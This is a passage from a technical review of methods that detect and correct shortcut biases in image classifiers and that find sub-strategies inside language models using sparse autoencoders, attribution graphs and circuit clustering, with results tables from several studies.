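These measures often conflict with the accuracies. RRR almost eliminated VGG16's reliance on the timestamp, but the TCAV distance fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. One reason is that TCAV counts the images with a positive sensitivity, however small. If a correction reduces every sensitivity to a hundredth of its former size, the score stays the same.

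In the more extreme case of the heart signals, the uncorrected network's TCAV distance was only 0.06, close to the value for no reliance on the static noise, even though the noise caused many false diagnoses. P-ClArC reduced these from 43 to 2 percent and RR-ClArC reduced them to 9 percent, while the TCAV distance rose slightly. Someone who checked this network with TCAV alone would probably have concluded that the noise didn't matter.

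Some of the agreement between the measures is also less informative than it looks. TCAV measures the network's sensitivity along the CAV, and RR-ClArC trains the network to have none. Similarly, RRR suppresses the effect of the same pixels over which the researchers then add up relevance. Accuracy on biased images is a more independent check.

### When the correction fails

A CAV can detect an artifact without capturing how the network uses it, as the results for the vision transformer show. The CAVs in its last layer identified images with the planted artifacts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. RR-ClArC reduced the network's average sensitivity along these CAVs to zero, but the biased accuracy hardly changed, rising from 27 to 31 percent for the circle and from 25 to 31 percent for brightness, and staying at 42 percent for the timestamp. Projecting out the CAV directions did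 no better.

The artifacts did affect the transformer's output. Adding them had lowered its accuracy by 51 to 55 points, and RRR, which doesn't use the CAV, raised the biased accuracy for the circle to 59 percent. The artifacts probably also acted through other directions in the layer. The failed correction is therefore evidence only against the claim that this direction is the bias.

A correction can also fail because the network has not learned another strategy to use instead. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues planted a line of text in one class of skin images. Adding the text to all the test images lowered VGG16's accuracy from 86.9 to 19.1 percent. The two ClArC methods they tested and another method that penalizes attention to a region left it between 18.9 and 21.0 percent, and RRR raised it only to 32.4 percent. The researchers suggest that retraining only the last layers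 was not enough for the network to learn another strategy. In the same experiment, a ClArC method that adds the artifact direction to every image during retraining raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the test images with the text from 30.2 to 79.4 percent.

For EfficientNet, the share of relevance on the text unexpectedly rose slightly after the correction, from 63.9 to 65.6 percent. The researchers attribute this to the method encouraging other strategies without directly penalizing the artifact. A heatmap of the corrected network would still suggest a strong bias.

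They also completed three rounds of the cycle on VGG16 with RRR, for skin markers, band-aids and rulers that were already in the data. Relevance on the band-aids fell from 45.5 to 15.7 percent and relevance on the rulers from 24.2 to 8.5 percent, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80 percent. After the first round, SpRAy showed a separate cluster of images with band-aids, which dissolved once the researchers corrected for the band-aids. This should happen if the cluster represented a sub-strategy. However, RRR acts on the gradients behind such explanations, which might also change the clusters. Accuracy on images with pasted band-aids rose by only 3 points, to 74.5 percent.

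### A comparison with eight counterexamples per group

In these experiments, the researchers had reliable labels for the artifact. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of correction methods under harder conditions, with few images and, in half of the tests, labels from SpRAy. They used five image collections:

| Collection | Task | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
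| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue or not | Color cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Growing or early-stage follicle in rat ovaries | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the *symmetric* version, 98 percent of the images in each class match the bias. For example, nearly all images of smiling people have a bold watermark, and nearly all the others have a faint one. In the *asymmetric* version, only one class has such an imbalance. Each group that breaks the pattern has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The follicle dataset has about 1,500 images and a natural bias.

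The networks, all ResNet-18s, learned the biases, but their usual scores looked normal. On the symmetric squares, validation accuracy was 97.5 percent. The *average group accuracy*, which gives equal weight to all four combinations of class and bias, was only 51.1 percent on test data, about the same as guessing.

The researchers compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two methods that don't use explanations. *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and *Group DRO* gives more weight to groups with large errors. These four methods need labels showing which images have the bias. The researchers also tested *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD), which doesn't need these labels. The table shows the average group accuracy in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is with true labels and the second is with labels from SpRAy.

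| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
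| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

With true labels, the methods based on explanations usually did better than the other two. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC scored about 3 points lower on average with SpRAy's labels than with true labels in the five cases where both results exist. The four cases with a single number are a more serious problem, because SpRAy produced no labels good enough to use.

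SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for the squares. For the symmetric smiling data, only 20 percent of the images that SpRAy put in one of the small groups belonged there. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so after trying many layers and settings, Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the result.

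The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's first success was finding a source tag on horse images. But the horse images either had the tag or didn't, while every face had a watermark, which varied continuously from faint to bold. Eight images may also be too few, and too different from one another, to form a cluster.

In other cases, SpRAy grouped images by a feature other than the bias under test. It grouped some of the Camelyon17 images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and the portraits by background color instead of gender. Both features happened to correlate with a class label in these small samples, so the network may have used them. These results still count as failures in the study, because a test with one known bias measures only whether a method finds that bias.

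Good corrections were also hard to identify. The researchers chose the layer and other settings using the validation images, which included only two from each small group. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond data, the first layer did best in validation, but the sixth would have done best on the test data. For RR-ClArC on the smiling data with SpRAy's labels, one of the rejected settings would have done about as well as the best result with true labels. The low score of 57.0 therefore came mostly from a bad choice of settings rather than a bad CAV.

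### Making counterexamples

CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the nine cases. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A generative model makes small changes to each image until the network's answer changes. A *teacher*, who may be a person, then decides whether the class has really changed. Suppose the network switches from "not blond" to "blond" after the generator adds make-up to a dark-haired person. The teacher labels the altered image "not blond", and it is added to the training data. After many such images, make-up is no longer a useful clue.

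It probably succeeded in the 2026 comparison mainly because it creates new examples for the groups that have only eight. It also avoids SpRAy's errors, because nobody has to sort the images by bias first. It works even if the training data contain no counterexamples, whereas DFR, Group DRO and RR-ClArC can't run without them.

However, the teacher in most of these experiments was a second network trained on data without the bias, which gave CFKD information about the valid feature that the other methods lacked. An unbiased classifier for the same task is arguably more useful than the perfect group labels the other methods had, although Bender and colleagues argue that those labels put CFKD at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent. In a smaller test on the squares, a human teacher also improved the network, though less than the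 unbiased network did. A teacher who answered at random lowered the network's accuracy to chance, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the gains.

The altered pictures can also reveal a bias, because they show what the network responds to. Before the correction, the generator changed the background of the squares, the watermark, the make-up or the size of the follicle. Afterward, it changed the square itself, the facial expression, the hair color or the cells inside the follicle. A heatmap could hardly have revealed the reliance on size, since it would highlight the follicle whether the network used its size or the cells inside it.

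Unlike SpRAy and PCX, CFKD doesn't show which images share a strategy, and its results depend on the quality of its generator. With two of the three alternative generators that Bender and colleagues tried, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1 percent instead of rising to 94.5. CFKD did not help on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data. Delzer and Bender couldn't tell from the altered tissue images what had gone wrong, because judging them takes a pathologist.

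### How planted artifacts differ from real ones

Planting an artifact is the only way to know for certain which images have it, but planted artifacts tend to be unusually strong. The clearest comparison is in *Reveal to Revise*, where Pahde and colleagues cut real band-aids out of some skin images and pasted them into others. The table shows the uncorrected networks' percent accuracy before and after they added each artifact to the test images.

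| Network | Real band-aid, before and after | Planted text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.1 → 71.5 | 86.9 → 19.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 → 76.8 | 89.5 → 35.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.4 → 80.1 | 90.8 → 30.2 |

The text lowered the networks' scores by 54 to 68 points and the band-aids by 5 to 9, though part of the band-aids' effect may come from covering the lesion. In ResNet-18, the band-aids and the text had similar shares of the relevance, 33.1 and 37.6 percent, so relevance poorly predicted how many answers would change.

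A planted artifact also looks much the same in every image, occurs in only one class and has no connection to anything else in the picture, so it is easy to find and to separate from valid features. In the 2025 medical study, the researchers measured the corrections only for planted artifacts, so the corrections may look better than they would for real ones. A pacemaker CAV may include valid evidence, so projecting it out would probably do more damage than projecting out one for a timestamp.

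Some real biases are impossible to paste into an image. Follicles grow as they mature, so their size is correlated with their stage, and making a follicle larger also changes how its cells look. Gender in the portraits consists of many small features, none of which is decisive. SpRAy's labels were also poor or missing in these cases.

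## Sub-strategies in language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can use different sub-strategies to arrive at the same token. ProtoTEx grouped sentences by their overall similarity inside the network, but did not show which features led to an answer. Showing this requires a set of concepts. Single neurons in language models rarely have a clear meaning, so since 2024 researchers have mostly used features from sparse autoencoders as concepts.

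A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024),

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x) \, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *x* is the vector of activations, each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a direction called a *feature*, and *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the amount of that feature in *x*. The term *b* is the same for every input, and *ε*(*x*) is the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalizes large errors and large total amounts, and the second penalty keeps most amounts at zero.

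For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the activations. On average, no more than 215 features were active per token. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance, and the researchers included them as extra items in their explanations. Raters who were machine learning researchers scored randomly chosen features at 52.8 for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. Other people might find both harder to interpret.

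### Grouping text by what drives the next word

To measure how much a feature matters, Marks and colleagues change its activation and record what happens to some measure *m* of the output. For a text *x* and a feature with activation *a*, the *indirect effect* is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x \mid a \leftarrow a'\big) - m(x)$$

The new value *a'* can come from a second text. If the first text begins "The teacher" and the second "The teachers", for example, the effect shows how much the feature contributes to choosing "is" over "are". Without a second text, *a'* is zero. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate all the effects from gradients. In its simplest form, with *a'* = 0 and *m* as the negative log probability of the next token, the estimate is

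$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = a \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(\text{next token})}{\partial a}$$

This is activation times gradient, which is nearly what LRP's epsilon rule gives in many image networks. A list of these effects for all features is therefore close to a concept relevance vector, but for a passage of text instead of an image.

The researchers used such vectors to sort passages from a large text collection. They kept only tokens that Pythia predicted correctly with high confidence and could not have copied from earlier in the passage. They tried several kinds of vector, including feature activations, feature effects and gradients for the model's weights. For most of these, they grouped 8,192 passages with spectral clustering, as SpRAy does with heatmaps.

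One group contained sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", and another contained passages in which the next word was "to". The features behind the second group revealed two mechanisms, though each group looked like a single behavior. One mechanism responded to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and the other to the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". These are good candidates for sub-strategies because they lead to the same word in different sentences. In the number sequences, by contrast, general features for counting upward worked together with narrow ones that detect a repeated pattern around a particular number.

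The clustering merged the two ways of predicting "to", so a group doesn't necessarily correspond to one sub-strategy. The evidence also comes mostly from reading examples. Marks and colleagues produced thousands of groups automatically but describe evaluating them as an open problem.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The same paper reports a more rigorous test of whether people can find and remove a bias by reading features. The method, SHIFT, computes which features a classifier relies on, has a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task, and switches off those that are not.

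Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A later version of the experiment added Gemma-2-2B.

Pythia's classifier relied on 67 features. The researchers looked at the passages where each feature was most active and judged 55 of the features irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". For Gemma, they removed 43 of 46 features. The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answers match the person's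 gender, and 50 means the classifier doesn't rely on gender.

| | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Judged features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
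| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Removing the judged features almost eliminated both models' reliance on gender. In Gemma, it also made the classifier worse at recognizing professions, but retraining on the same biased biographies repaired this. The bias did not return because the gender features stayed off. The result is nearly as good as training on balanced data. This is especially impressive because the training data contained no counterexamples, and several of the correction methods for image networks can't run without them.

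Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them with gender labels that SHIFT did not use. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to recognize professions. In Gemma, removing them lowered the worst group's accuracy to 5.6 percent.

However, the researchers who judged the features had also designed the bias, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone unaware of it would do. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations failed when people didn't already suspect a bias. Gender is also easier to recognize in the biographies, where many of the features respond to pronouns or names, than in the celebrity portraits.

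SHIFT also averages the effects over all the biographies, so it can't show whether a classifier relied on pronouns for some people and on first names for others.

### Parallel pathways in one addition

Most work on language models looks at how features combine within a single prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic published *attribution graphs*, a method that shows how features influence each other as the model produces one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024.

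Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each token. The method builds a *replacement model*, in which learned features replace the MLP neurons. These features predict the outputs of the MLP layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives. Each feature can contribute to several later layers. The replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

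For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best version of the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each layer's output as an error term and copy the attention patterns from the original. The outputs then match exactly for that prompt, though the two models may still compute them differently.

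In the resulting graph, the influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection. This has the same form as the contribution *z<sub>ij</sub>* in LRP, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. The method then removes the least influential features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features while losing about 20 percent of the explained behavior. People group the remaining features by hand and give each group a name.

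For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows two main pathways. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, they produce 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which matches neither pathway.

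To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values and observed the effects.

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The answer changes to 98. The last-digit pathway fails, but the rough size stays about the same. |
| Second number ends in 9 | The answer changes to 91. |
| Rough size of either number | The rough sum disappears, but the last-digit pathway is unaffected. |

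The separation between the pathways is good evidence that they exist in the original model, but the details are less certain. The answer 98 would make sense if the model were adding 9 to 9, but by the same logic the second intervention should give 92 instead of 91. Reversing a feature's sign can also produce a more unnatural state than setting it to zero.

More systematic checks gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of switching the first one off (rank correlation of 0.72). When the researchers disturbed both the original model and the replacement model, the changes one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

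Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. The method often fails when the important step is deciding which earlier token to attend to, because it copies the attention patterns without explaining them. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model repeated the letter of the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the answer.

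Parallel pathways appeared in almost every prompt. For example, Haiku's answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball drew on features specific to Jordan and on a general tendency to name a sport. Such pathways contribute to the same prediction, just as the court, the ball and the players' outfits can all help an image classifier recognize a picture of basketball. They are therefore not sub-strategies in the sense used for image classifiers. Finding sub-strategies would require comparing the graphs of many prompts, for example to see whether the model relies mainly on one pathway for some addition problems.

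### Comparing explanations across many prompts

Few studies make this comparison. Several recent tools group the features within graphs, mainly so that people don't have to do it by hand. *ADAG* (2026) sorts features into 64 groups by their influences across a set of questions about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model name groups among the 50 most influential features for a prompt. The model's instructions forbid groups for grammatical patterns, so this method would probably have missed the two routes to the word "to".

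The closest equivalent to grouping concept relevance vectors comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Researchers usually find one by scoring every connection for each prompt and averaging the scores, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. They then test the circuit *C* by disabling everything else:

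$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures how strongly the model's output favors the correct answer over a wrong one, *G* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every connection disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

Rai and colleagues showed that this test doesn't reveal whether a circuit mixes several mechanisms. They combined addition problems with the unrelated task of remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

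| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. But 15 percent of its connections appeared only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the box circuit, so it was largely two mechanisms side by side. A PCX prototype could likewise combine two sub-strategies and still get a good deletion score, since that score only shows that the prototype's concepts matter to the prediction.

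The researchers then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote several variants of each task, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. The table gives the number of pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
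| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. The box task also shows that the differences can be gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in a list scored 0.93 on questions about that object and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the circuits overlapped less the farther apart the objects were in the list, with no clear boundary between two ways of solving the task.

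The researchers grouped the prompts to find such differences without knowing the variants. For each prompt, they marked the connections that made up 99 percent of the total attribution and reduced the resulting list to 20 numbers. They then applied k-means to these numbers across all prompts. When the prompts came from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task.

The results within a task were weaker. For the seven clearest pairs, the method put the two variants into different groups, and 87 to 100 percent of the prompts in a group came from one variant, compared with the 50 percent expected from random grouping. The circuits found from these groups showed a clear division for four of the seven pairs and a weaker one for a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed a division for two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.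 The researchers set the number of groups to the number of variants because the automatic criterion produced too many groups.

They describe the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right. They don't specify how to assign a new prompt to a group, whereas PCX assigns new images using its mixture model.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention layers, which attribution graphs do not explain. Its method, ACC++, traces which earlier components cause the model to attend to a particular token and builds a separate circuit for each prompt. The researchers applied it to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

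The circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The signals passing between components also differed between clusters, which suggests that the models identified the right name in different ways. This is probably the best evidence so far of sub-strategies within one language task, but the prompts came from a limited set of sentence patterns, and clusters might be much less distinct in ordinary text.

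### What differs from image classifiers

As with image models, researchers can score a language model's internal features, compare the scores across inputs and intervene to test the result. But SpRAy and PCX first sort images by class, and a language model that writes free text has no fixed classes.

Grouping by the next token is a poor substitute, because "to" or "5" can appear for many unrelated reasons. Choosing a task, as Rai and colleagues did, means deciding in advance which prompts belong together. The researcher also has to choose what to measure. For example, a feature for "a verb comes next" might add 4 to the scores of both "is" and "are", while a feature for "singular subject" adds 2 to the score of "is".

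| Output being explained | Verb comes next | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "is" | 4 | 2 |
| Score for "is" minus score for "are" | 0 | 2 |

The first measure makes the grammar of the sentence look most important, while the second shows only what decides between the two verbs. Grouping the same sentences by one measure could give different sub-strategies than grouping them by the other.

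A language model's answer usually runs over many tokens, while each attribution graph explains only one. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Intervening on these features changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. Marks and colleagues add up each feature's effects over all positions in ordinary text, much as PCX adds up relevance over an image. This makes passages of different lengths comparable, but for the couplet it would discard the evidence that the model selected the rhyme in advance.

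The features also depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. Larger dictionaries may split one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose two prompts both get a contribution of 4 from a "Texas" feature. If a larger dictionary has separate features for Texan law and Texan cities, the contributions might become (4, 0) and (0, 4). The prompts would then seem to use different strategies, although the model has not changed. Image researchers face a similar choice between channels and directions, but channels are part of the network, whereas dictionary features vary even between training runs with different random seeds.

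The type of dictionary also affects how many steps an explanation shows. For one question about a capital, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps when features could contribute to several layers, and 3.7 when each could contribute to only one. In a similar example, letting features contribute to several layers collapsed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter paths are easier to read but may leave out steps that the original model takes.

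The methods of Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues avoid this problem because they work with the model's own components, but these are often harder to name. By a fairly lenient statistical test, 63 percent of the signals that ACC++ found in GPT-2 had a meaningful description, compared with 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B.
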